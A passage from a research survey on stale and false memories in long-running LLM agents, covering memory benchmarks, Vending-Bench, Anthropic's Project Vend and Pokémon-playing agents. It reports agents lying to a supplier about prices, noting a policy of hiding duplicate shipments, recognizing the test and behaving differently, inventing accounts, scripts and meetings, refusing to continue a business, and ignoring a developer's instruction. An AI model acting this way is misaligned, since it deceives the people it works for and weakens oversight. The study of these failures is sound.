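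When DeepSeek read only the relevant sessions, it answered 270 of 306 questions correctly, and just 8 of its 36 failures were on knowledge updates. Models can therefore answer most of these questions when given the right text, but keeping that text available is harder. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a test in which an agent maintained its own limited memory, and its accuracy on the update questions fell from 68 to 28 percent as the conversations became 24 times longer.

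### MemoryAgentBench

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) presents MemoryAgentBench, which includes a test of "selective forgetting". The agent reads a numbered list of facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, and is instructed to use the higher-numbered fact when two conflict. In one list, statement 158 gives New Delhi as the capital of India and statement 341 gives Grosseto, so the agent should answer Grosseto. Single-hop questions require one fact, while multi-hop questions require several, such as a question asking for the capital of the country where a certain footballer's sport began.

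The four lists range from 6,000 to 262,000 tokens, and each has 100 questions of each kind. An answer counts as correct if it contains the expected words, so one that names both the old and the new value could pass. These 2025 results are for the longest list, and all the memory systems used GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, reading the list | 78% | 28% |
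| GPT-4o, reading the last 128,000 tokens | 60% | 5% |
| HippoRAG-v2 (graph search) | 54% | 5% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 48% | 3% |
| MemGPT | 28% | 3% |
| Mem0 | 18% | 2% |
| Zep | 7% | 3% |

The comparison is slightly uneven because, to save money, the team fed the list to Mem0 and Zep in pieces of 4,096 tokens, while the keyword search used pieces of 512. Mem0 has since replaced its updating method.

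*Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) measured how much of the test a simple program could solve without a language model. The program keeps the latest statement about each fact and looks up the answer. It answered 80 percent of the 800 questions correctly, including 94 percent of the single-hop ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the whole list, got 90 percent of the single-hop questions and 60 percent of the multi-hop questions right. The single-hop half is largely solved for models that can read the list, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind the models of late 2026.

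For 67 questions, 60 of them multi-hop, the official answer depends on a statement that the list later overwrites. One is the question about the footballer, for which the official answer is New Delhi. A system that updated every fact perfectly would be marked wrong on almost all of these questions. They make up a third of the multi-hop questions on the longest list, so a low score there is poor evidence that a memory fails to update.

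Models also have trouble with long lists and multi-hop reasoning. On the longest list, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered only 4 of the 36 multi-hop questions that the simple program solved.

### HaluMem

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) checks the memory as well as the answers. It uses scripted conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users, with about 1,500 exchanges per user. In one example, the assistant recalls that a user's health has improved to "good", and the user replies that it has since worsened to "poor", so the memory should be updated to "poor". The scripts contain 14,948 labelled pieces of information, including 3,122 updates, and come with 3,467 questions.

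GPT-4o judges three stages separately:

1. For extraction, it checks how many of the labelled facts the system stored.
2. For updating, the program retrieves the ten entries closest to each changed fact, and GPT-4o decides whether the update is correct, wrong or missing.
3. For answering, GPT-4o answers each question from 20 retrieved entries, and the judge marks the answer correct, wrong or missing.

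The table shows percentages for histories of about 160,000 tokens per user, then for histories that unrelated conversation lengthens to a million.

| System | Facts stored | Updates correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 → 81.9 | 62.1 → 65.3 | 67.2 → 64.4 |
| Zep | not measured | 47.3 → 37.4 | 55.5 → 50.2 |
| Mem0 with graph | 43.3 → 2.2 | 24.5 → 1.5 | 54.7 → 32.4 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 → 53.0 | 16.4 → 17.0 | 54.1 → 53.8 |
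| Mem0 | 42.9 → 3.2 | 25.5 → 1.5 | 53.0 → 28.1 |
| Memobase | 14.6 → 6.2 | 5.2 → 4.1 | 35.3 → 33.6 |

Zep and Supermemory have nearly the same answer score on the shorter histories, but Zep made almost three times as many updates correctly. The answer scores alone don't show that Supermemory's updating needs work. The stage scores show that nearly all failed updates were missing, and at most 1.2 percent were wrong. Chen, Niu and colleagues explain that the systems often hadn't stored the original fact, so they had nothing to update. If they had stored it, a missed update would leave a false entry in memory.

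The mix of questions partly explains why scores for answering can be so much higher than scores for updating. Only 180 of the 3,467 questions ask directly about a change. Another 828 ask about things the user never mentioned, and the correct response is that the assistant doesn't know. A system with an empty memory could get all 828 right, which may be how Mem0 answered 28 percent of the questions correctly after storing 3 percent of the facts.

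MemOS gives the best answers, but it also stores many falsehoods. The scripts include false statements by the assistant that the user neither confirms nor corrects. In the shorter histories, MemOS stored 55 percent of these and Mem0 stored 43 percent. In the longer ones, MemOS stored 71 percent. This may be the benchmark's most informative score for a long-running agent, because it measures how often an assistant's own mistake becomes a memory.

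Several of the benchmark's authors also developed MemOS, so its lead needs confirmation from an outside team.

### What a final answer hides

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) objects that LongMemEval and MemoryAgentBench check for the latest fact but not for the removal of the old one. Suppose the shop agent's memory holds both dates for order 17. The agent passes a single question about when the order came by answering Wednesday, even though the false date remains in memory.

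The difference matters more the longer an agent runs. If the agent picks the right entry with probability *p* each time, and the lookups are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in *n* lookups is

$$1 - p^n$$

If each lookup is correct with probability *p* = 0.9, the chance of at least one error is 10 percent for a single test question and 96 percent for 30 independent lookups. Real lookups are not independent, so the agent might be right 29 times and then fail when a plan mentions Monday.

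A system can answer correctly without updating its memory. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's audit, a program that kept the first statement about each fact still solved 116 of the 642 questions solved by the program that kept the newest one.

A wrong answer can also come from a memory that holds the right fact, and cleaning the store would not fix such failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp built a keyword-search agent that retrieved every statement it needed for 496 questions but answered only 262 of them correctly. *Conversational Hallucination Drift* (Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya) found invented answers on LongMemEval even when the correct answer was in the context window.

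### Newer tests

Fan and colleagues' own benchmark, StateMemBench, classifies each answer as current, outdated or otherwise wrong. For example, a research team might say that it needs five outside annotators because of its workload. If the workload later changes, the agent has to work out the number of annotators again. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Mem0 gave the current value for 18 percent of 322 questions and the outdated one for 60 percent. StateMem gave the current value for 36 percent and the outdated one for 49 percent.

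These scores are weak evidence of how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the team chose scenarios in which simple shortcuts, such as trusting the most recent mention, give the wrong answer. StateMem's rules also resemble the ones that generated the test, so Fan and colleagues treat its lead as an upper limit. Some scenarios test for the opposite mistake, discarding an old value that is still right.

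*Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) introduces MemTransit, a benchmark that tests how a model updates memory. The model receives a statement, the current memory and some evidence, and must decide whether to add the statement, revise an entry, ignore a repeat, reject a false claim or leave the matter open. The benchmark has more than 1,000 examples of each of these five actions. It also compares the resulting memory with a reference, so a model that correctly decides to revise but changes the wrong record gets no credit for a correct update. The options to reject a claim or leave it open are useful additions because a test that always treats the newest statement as true rewards a system for accepting a false correction.

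*Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) also tests the memory store itself by having a language model judge whether the active facts support an expected claim. This check finds missing facts, but it would not detect a false entry stored beside a true one.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a successor to LongMemEval, replaces the conversations with up to 500 recorded runs by agents that use websites, about 115 million tokens in all. Its 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague would know, such as the steps for a common task or a form that tends to fail. The questions about change concern how a website responds to an action, not whether a stored fact has since become false. The best system, which kept the raw runs as files and had a programming agent search them, scored 72.5 percent, compared with 48.5 percent for the strongest ordinary retrieval baseline.

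### When nobody supplies the correction

In most of these tests, a script supplies the correction in words. The shop agent has to work out the correction about order 17 without being told, by connecting an empty shelf with something it wrote on Monday.

*STALE* tests part of this, because its users never say that the old fact has changed. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, LightMem scored 18 percent overall, Mem0 and LiCoMemory 8 each, Zep 6 and A-Mem 5, while the model without any memory system scored 9. Chao and colleagues also found that when the new evidence arrived, LightMem's search retrieved the old memory in 61 percent of cases, but LightMem marked only 3 percent of those old memories as needing an update and left the rest unchanged, even though it had both facts.

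Other tests have no user, but Hu and Ramachandran make the correct value plainly visible, and Sun and Zhang ask the model to check its notes, which hints that some may be wrong. TEPA's simulated agent learns of a change only when its attempts fail, though it follows fixed rules.

Xu and colleagues' test, in which a service renames a field, most closely resembles a long run because the agent formed the outdated belief itself and isn't told about the change. However, the belief was true when the agent formed it. In EAL-Bench, models do write false permissions into memory by mistake, but they can't discover the error by acting on those permissions.

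None of these benchmarks covers the whole sequence, in which an agent writes a false note, acts on it, sees a result that doesn't fit, and traces the problem back to the note. Choi and colleagues followed part of this sequence in a single case, the run with the empty pot. A simulated world would make a larger test possible, because the true state is always available and a program could compare every memory entry with it at every step. The program could count how long each false entry survived, how often the agent acted on it, and whether a correction reached its copies.

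A test of self-correction should give more credit for replacing a false note than for deleting it, because agents in *StateWise* completed 81 percent of tasks when they had the correct record and 45 percent when they didn't.

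## Simulated and real shops run by agents

A simulated shop covers more of that sequence, because the agent forms a false belief on its own, acts on it and gets a result that conflicts with it. In Vending-Bench, the February 2025 simulation that the example of order 17 is based on, many agents went wrong when they got such a result.

### How a late delivery could end a business

In Backlund and Petersson's simulation, each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate its vending machine. The agent found suppliers on the web and ordered from them by email. A second agent, which stood in for a human helper, stocked the machine, set prices and collected the cash. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history and had to rely on its scratchpad, key-value store and vector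 database for anything older.

Runs usually failed after the agent assumed that goods had arrived on their expected delivery date. It told the helper to stock the machine, and the helper reported errors because the goods weren't in the storeroom yet. The agent then blamed something other than a late delivery and tried to fix that.

The agent could have solved the problem by waiting for the delivery notice or checking the storeroom again later. In the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent looked for a support team that did not exist. It also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the business, so it announced that it was closing. When the daily fee kept leaving its account, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI and refused to continue, although it still had $476.

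The worst run with o3-mini began with the same mistake. Later, the agent typed its tool calls as ordinary text, so none of them ran for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite error. It checked the storeroom once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had charged it and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day, threatening legal action and eventually giving a deadline of one second.

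One agent, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, had declared the business a failure by message 245 but eventually recovered. More than 800 messages later, it reread a delivery email and noticed that the supplier had sent it after the failed attempt to stock the machine. It then had the machine stocked and made some sales. This was an open correction that depended on having the original, dated email. A note that said only "restocking failed" would not have shown which event came first.

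Small risks like this add up over a long run. Let *m* be the chance that the agent misjudges a delivery and *u* the chance that it then never recovers. If orders are independent, the chance of a breakdown within *n* orders is

$$1-(1-mu)^n$$

If *m* is 10 percent and *u* is 20 percent, both invented values, an agent has a 45 percent chance of breaking down within 30 orders. Halving either value reduces this to 26 percent. An agent that often misjudges deliveries can therefore run a shop for a long time if it checks again when something fails.

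### Whether the memory was to blame

Sonnet's daily notes can't have misled it, because it never read them. Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini agents that could read different amounts of their history. Agents that could read 60,000 tokens did worse than those that could read 10,000. All the agents used their memory stores about equally often, so those with a shorter history did not make up for it by using the stores more.

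The result is weak evidence about the best length of history. With the usual 30,000 tokens, only two of GPT-4o mini's five runs ended with a gain, so one or two lucky runs could change the ranking. The result still counts against the explanation that the agents failed because they had too little history to read.

The table compares how long each model kept selling with how long it took to fill its 30,000 tokens of history. The figures are averages.

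| Model | Final net worth | Days until sales stopped | Days until history was full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | 25 | 111 |

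The correlation between the last two columns is only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input alone can't explain the decline. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the history had reached its limit and was no longer growing.

This doesn't rule out forgetting. Once the history is full, every new message pushes out an old one, so an agent that ignores its notes starts to lose facts. The low correlation also depends on Gemini 2.0 Pro, and without that model the figures in the table give a correlation of 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and lowest results are identical, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. Even a correlation of 0.81 wouldn't show that forgetting stopped the sales, because a model that writes little each day takes longer to fill its history and may also take longer to run into trouble.

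The logs are better evidence. In them, the typical false belief comes from the date in an email, not from a stored note, and the agent could have checked the storeroom again. The study is therefore evidence against blaming the memory store for these breakdowns. It can't show which kind of memory store works best, because every agent had all three kinds and Backlund and Petersson did not compare them.

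### Vending-Bench 2

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since replaced the test with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent runs the machine for a simulated year and is scored only on its final bank balance. Deliveries can be late, suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The new version also has better note-taking tools and a reminder system, which could help with notes that an agent writes and never reads.

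A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to the online summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent can read 69,000 tokens at a time, and the program trims the rest automatically. An agent therefore still can't fit the whole year's messages in its context window, even if its model could read much more.

The table gives selected scores as of mid-November 2026, averaged over several runs. They come from Andon Labs' leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

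| Model | Developer | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to the research group Epoch AI. That is nearly four times the best score.

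The top models now use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of the decline that occurred in every model in 2025. We can't tell how much the new note-taking tools contributed, because Andon Labs changed the rules and scoring at the same time, and the models are now far more capable. The dollar amounts aren't comparable either, since the first test also counted unsold stock and limited the number of messages instead of days.

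An agent can score well and still have inaccurate memories. Andon Labs reports that models "misremember prices all the time", so it needs a rule to separate errors from lies. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda, then thirteen steps later told another supplier that it was paying $1.00. The second supplier matched the invented price. If the agent later searched its sent emails for what it used to pay, it could find the $1.00 figure and take it as true.

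Notes can also preserve bad behaviour without containing anything false, so checking them for accuracy would not catch the problem. Grok 4.7 sometimes received the same shipment twice, and it wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide this. An agent that reads such a note can repeat the behaviour without deciding again each time.

Claude Fable 5.2 had a different problem, because it recognized the test and recalled from the original paper how the simulation calculates demand. When a supplier closed, it suspected a trap, and it treated customers' complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders and paid about 40 percent more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to caution, and 新智元 adds that Fable's memory also fell behind but gives no example. Fable's suspicions were partly right, because the simulation includes dishonest suppliers and sudden closures.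 But the suspicions came from its training, so correcting its notes would not have removed them.

### Project Vend's first month

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The agent, named Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It dealt with customers through Slack and paid Andon Labs' staff to restock the shelves. Because the shop's full history would not fit in the context window, the agent had tools for keeping notes, for example on its balance and expected cash flow.

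For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account that it had invented. This could happen if an agent kept retrieving a false entry from its notes, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the account was in Claudius's notes. The model could also have copied the account from its own earlier messages, or invented it more than once. Each cause would need a different fix, and deleting a note would help only if the account was in the notes.

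Claudius offered Anthropic's employees 25 percent off, although they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It may have failed to write the decision down, failed to read what it wrote, or read it and given in to the next customer who asked. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant such requests, which a better memory would not fix.

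On March 31, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When a real employee objected, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the family's address in the television series The Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

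Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team, at which it supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. The meeting never took place. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

Claudius thus recovered from a more harmful false belief but added a new false entry to its notes. Someone who watched only its behaviour would have seen the correction and missed the new error. The note may have helped Claudius drop the claim by giving it a reason that fitted everything it had already written. But Claudius may equally have changed its mind first and written the note afterwards. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how it ended. To find out whether the note helped, someone would have had to restart a copy of the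 agent from that morning without the note.

### New tools in the second phase

Anthropic called learning and memory substantial challenges in the first phase, and then changed how the agent, Claudius, kept track of its business. *Project Vend 2*, an online summary of the second phase, lists a database of customers, suppliers and orders, an inventory that shows each item's cost, and reminders that Claudius can set for itself. Anthropic also added payment links so that Claudius could collect payment before ordering anything.

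Some of these tools reduce how much the agent has to remember. In the first phase, Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without doing any research. The inventory now shows the cost, so Claudius no longer has to recall or guess it. Anthropic introduced payment links to protect Claudius from customers who don't pay, but the links could also prevent it from inventing another payment account, as long as ordinary software fills in the destination. A reminder brings a task back at a set time, even if the agent doesn't search for it.

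A customer database offers less protection against errors if the agent fills it in. If the agent wrongly records order 17 as delivered, the entry is as false in a database as on a scratchpad, and a person may be more inclined to believe the database. The entry would be safer if only a barcode scan or a stock count could change it.

The shop did better in its second phase, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the phase went on, Anthropic reports in captions that MarketNews reposted. Anthropic also warns there that the phases are not clearly separated, because it kept changing the setup throughout. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5 replaced the original model, and that new shops opened in New York and London. Claudius also got a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash that could set targets for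 it.

Any of these changes could have raised profits. Anthropic did not run a second shop with the new model and the old notes, so we can't tell how much the memory tools contributed. Profit is also a poor measure of how accurate the notes were, since one foolish purchase can cost more than many false notes. For example, the steepest financial drop in Claudius's first month came from buying the metal cubes.

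### What other field deployments reveal about notes

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report* (2025) counts more than 500 users, six language models and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

The agents sometimes gave customers false information, for instance about the status of a special order. Andon Labs says this happened either because the right information no longer fitted in the context window or because the agent did not check its claim with a tool. When a customer objected, the agent usually apologized and corrected itself. These errors came from missing information, so they were easier to correct than a false note would have been, but the correction depended on a customer who knew the claim was wrong.

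An agent running on GPT-5 also claimed to have a script that filled an Amazon shopping cart and stopped before payment, but no such script existed. When asked for details, the agent made up the script's name, inputs and return value. Mem0's current design stores the agent's statements with the same weight as the user's. With a design like that, an agent in a later session could find a complete technical description of the script and no sign that it was invented.

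The clearest example of an agent filling its own memory with errors comes from a shop run by several agents. Customers wanted refunds, which Andon Labs' staff handled by hand. When the staff had not answered for just over half an hour, the managing agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, described the delay as a permanent failure of the payment system. It also created many notes and tasks in the same tone, and Andon Labs calls them practically meaningless. The company has seen this kind of language grow over time as models exchange messages with themselves and with one another. In extreme cases, the agents stopped using their tools efficiently.

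Notes could contribute to this process if rereading "permanently blocked" leads the agent to write it again. But the conversation alone could produce the same effect, and Andon Labs did not test whether the agent would calm down without its notes.

Even the operator, Andon Labs, has trouble checking such claims. It gives its agents private notes and tells them that nobody else can read these, but monitors the notes anyway. Other language models check for misconduct as it happens, but they process only short stretches of the log and often can't verify an agent's statements, so Andon Labs also has a reasoning model review longer sections afterwards. Outsiders see less because the company anonymized and shortened its published examples. They can't trace a note from when an agent wrote it to when the agent acted on it, or count how many false notes did no harm.

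The businesses that agents ran in 2026 have produced more sales figures than evidence about the agents' notes, and it is impossible to tell from sales figures alone whether a poor result came from a false note or a bad business idea. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own companies and try to make a profit in the real world. One company that prints funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of physical shops, and the news tracker Distill Intelligence reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor for one of them, Mona.

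Researchers could use Vending-Bench 2 for a cheap, controlled comparison of memory designs. A simulated year costs $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol, according to Andon Labs, so five runs with each of three designs would cost about $1,560. Scores vary so much between runs that five per design would be enough to detect only a large difference in profit. But researchers could plant the false note "Order 17 has arrived" in every agent's memory on the same day, then compare how long each agent keeps it and how often it tries to stock goods that haven't arrived.

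## Public Pokémon runs and their knowledge bases

Outsiders see only short excerpts from the logs of most agent-run shops. Pokémon runs are easier to follow because their developers stream them live, and viewers have recorded what the agents believed and how long each mistake lasted. In Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue, which are nearly identical, the player catches and trains creatures, wins eight badges and then beats a series of expert opponents. A person needs about 26 hours to finish either game.

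David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, started Claude Plays Pokémon in early 2025. In Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, he says he wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks. Joel Zhang, a software engineer who doesn't work for Google, started Gemini Plays Pokémon in March 2025.

### What the agents could write down

Claude kept a knowledge base that it could edit. A second instance of Claude acted as a critic and helped maintain it (Bradshaw, 2025, *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*). After one attempt got stuck, the project added short-term and long-term text files that Claude could edit and archive. The program also summarized the conversation periodically (Bradshaw, 2025, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*).

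According to *Claude Plays Pokemon*, an online description of the project, Anthropic said that Claude was instructed not to trust its own knowledge and to use the knowledge base instead. This could keep out mistakes from training, but it also makes Claude more likely to trust a false note.

Gemini couldn't write free-form notes at first. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang's page about the project, lists them only as a possible addition. The table shows what Gemini had instead, based on Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), whose appendix covers the run.

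| Text in Gemini's context | Who writes it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Gemini | Whenever Gemini decides |
| Summary of recent play | Gemini | Every 100 turns |
| Summary of the earlier summaries | Gemini | Every 1,000 turns |
| Critique of its play | A second instance of Gemini | Every 25 turns |
| Map of explored areas | Ordinary code | When Gemini explores a new tile |

The map is the only one of these that no language model writes. The code takes each tile's type from the game's own data, so Gemini can't introduce errors into the map by misreading the screen. Claude had to work out more from the screen, which may be why many of its known errors concern objects and routes, while Gemini's best-known error concerns the plot.

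### The search for the Tea

At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded several times that it needed the Tea. Google reports that the model spent many hours looking for the item or trying to give it to the guard.

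The error came from training, where Gemini had learned about both versions of the game and mixed them up. It could then enter the stored text in two ways. Gemini could write "get the Tea" as a goal, which is how *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a commentary on the report, explains such fixations. The critic could also suggest getting the Tea, because each critique included a "walkthrough" of what to do next. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* warns that the critic wrote these walkthroughs from the model's training knowledge and that they were often wrong. Google blames both goal-setting and the critic for such fixations, but it doesn't publish the log from when the Tea first appeared.

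The error lasted partly because nothing in the game could disprove it. When Voyager, the Minecraft agent, tried to craft an axe that doesn't exist, the game returned an error message. Gemini got no such message, because failing to find the Tea in one building didn't rule out that it was in the next.

The false claim about the Tea could also spread to several texts. Over 1,000 turns, the critic writes 40 critiques, and Gemini writes 10 summaries that replace the original messages. If the goals, the latest summary and the latest critique each had an independent 50% chance of omitting the Tea, all three would omit it only one time in eight. Even then, the model can repeat the mistake from its training, just as an agent can relearn a deleted lesson from old logs.

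The critic was a poor safeguard here because it had learned the same facts as the agent it was checking. Asadolahi and colleagues found the same weakness in models that judge stored answers.

Gemini finished the game, so it must have eventually given the guard a drink, but Google doesn't explain what changed its behaviour. In the second run, the prompt told Gemini to act as a completely new player and disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Google says this avoided several mix-ups with other games but may have hurt Gemini at a few critical points where that knowledge would have been useful.

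### Context poisoning and deliberate fainting

Google uses the term "context poisoning" for when many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, contain misinformation about the game's state, with no attacker involved. Google says that this can take a very long time to undo and that the agent may meanwhile pursue impossible or irrelevant goals. In one example, Gemini planned to walk in and out of a house to try to get a guard to move.

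Another result was the "black-out" strategy, which Gemini sometimes used instead of trying to walk out of an area. It made its whole team faint on purpose, because the game then moves the player to the nearest Pokémon Center, heals the team, and takes half of the player's money. An agent that judged this plan only by whether it left the area could count it as a success and use it again.

Long contexts, as well as context poisoning, may cause such behaviour. Google observed that when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. It calls this observation anecdotal and says the two problems are closely related. To separate them, someone would have to restart the agent from the same point without the false statements, as Cloos and colleagues did with their island agent.

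Claude made a different mistake after fainting by accident in Mt. Moon, a cave near the start of the game. When it lost the battle, the game returned it to a Pokémon Center it had visited before entering the cave. According to Bradshaw, Claude wrongly concluded that it had already got through the cave and deleted all its notes on the routes, which it still needed. Archiving the files would have kept them available.

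### What ended a false belief

Contact with the game helped most when the agent saw something its belief couldn't explain. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 walked past a Pokémon Center labelled "Poké" and decided from its blue roof that it was the shop. Later it was confused to find a building labelled "Mart", went back to a screenshot it had saved, and concluded that the earlier building was probably the Pokémon Center. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026) describes this episode but expresses doubt that saved screenshots decided the run's outcome. Still, the screenshot allowed Claude to correct its interpretation, which a note saying "shop, blue roof" might not have done.

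An agent can also get past an obstacle without correcting the belief that caused it. Claude Opus 4.5 was convinced that items on the ground were worthless. It spent just over 50,000 steps in Silph Co., an office building where the key it needed was on the ground. It often mistook the key for an unimportant character. On one visit it picked up the key for no apparent reason. Soon afterwards it ignored the Gold Teeth, another item it needed that was on the ground, so the belief had probably survived.

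Leaving a problem and coming back later sometimes helped. Opus 4.7 mistook a door in Silph Co. for a conveyor belt and couldn't work out where to use its key. It gave up, did something else, and recognized the door on a later visit. The break may have helped by clearing the failed attempts from its context window, but nobody tested that.

Clearing the conversation can't remove an error that is also in the notes. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) describes a run in which a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. The model relied on this note over the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until the developer abandoned the run. Later runs included an instruction to treat notes as past guesses and test any claim that the game was frozen.

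Developers corrected some errors directly. During the first Gemini run, Zhang told the agent that it had to speak to one character twice to get a certain key. He also changed the prompt to discourage planning routes between floors, because he had noticed Gemini inventing them. Such help didn't always work. When he told Gemini to stay on one floor of a hideout and solve its maze, it refused and left the floor, according to Bradshaw. Gemini solved the maze only after Zhang added a pathfinder, another instance of Gemini that plans routes.

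Google says the critic is meant to point out hallucinations, but gives no example of it removing a particular false belief. Claude's program no longer has a critic, and Opus 4.7 finished the game without one.

### Why the second Gemini run took half as long

Gemini finished its first run in 813 hours and its second in 406.5, but several things changed between them.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
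| Start | March 28, 2025 | May 22, 2025 |
| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental 03-25 | Preview 05-06 |
| Prompts and tools | Changed during the run | Fixed |
| Told to disregard prior knowledge | No | Yes |
| Attempts at the Safari Zone | 17 | 5 |
| Time to finish | 813 hours | 406.5 hours |

The new model version could explain part of the gain. When Google ran different Gemini models with the same program, the agent's speed depended strongly on the model. The tools could explain another part, because the second run had them from the start. In the first run, Gemini had no pathfinder until mid-April, and Zhang added a helper for boulder puzzles only after Gemini had solved two of the four in Victory Road, the last cave. The second run was faster even though it included the Seafoam Islands, a difficult optional area that the first run had skipped.

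Memory may have helped too, since the prompt kept some false beliefs out of the goals. But both runs relied on summaries, and Google reports no test in which only the memory changed. Luck also matters in a comparison of two runs. Gemini failed one attempt at the Safari Zone because its bag was too full to accept an item, and the time Claude needed for Mt. Moon varied widely between attempts. Bradshaw estimates that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might have taken a year at the speed of 2025 models.

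### Which errors later models still make

Newer models keep tidier notes. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* summarizes Anthropic's comparison of two of its models after 14,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into folders, including one with lessons from its own failures, and had won three badges.

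Notes about places also became more reliable. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 ignored the Gold Teeth at first, but when it realized that it had to go back for them, it used its notes to return there quickly.

The same model's notes failed in the Cinnabar Mansion, where switches move barriers. The model couldn't work out which switch affected which barrier and kept writing down mistakes. It needed 112,000 steps to find the key there, almost half of the 230,000 it had taken by early 2026. Movable barriers are harder to keep accurate notes on than fixed locations, because pressing a switch can make a correct note about an open barrier false.

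Claude was still deleting good notes at least a year after Mt. Moon. Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, then spent months on its puzzles, which involve pushing boulders onto switches. According to a viewer's comment on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Claude had written down what a switch looks like, and the note helped with later puzzles until Claude deleted it while tidying its memory.

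Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. Another viewer says its good notes on the boulder puzzles let it solve them again quickly. But in one puzzle, both its notes and its screenshots showed a switch to the left, and it still took nearly a day before it kept pushing the boulder that way. The main improvement was probably in vision, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches clearly. The program had also changed to let it zoom in, save screenshots and press more buttons per step, so we can't tell from this run how much better the notes were.

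Gemini also needs less help than it used to. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that in a race through the longer Pokémon Crystal, Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won four. Around March 2026, Gemini beat Blue without the automatic map, the pathfinder or the boulder helper, although it could write its own route-finding scripts.

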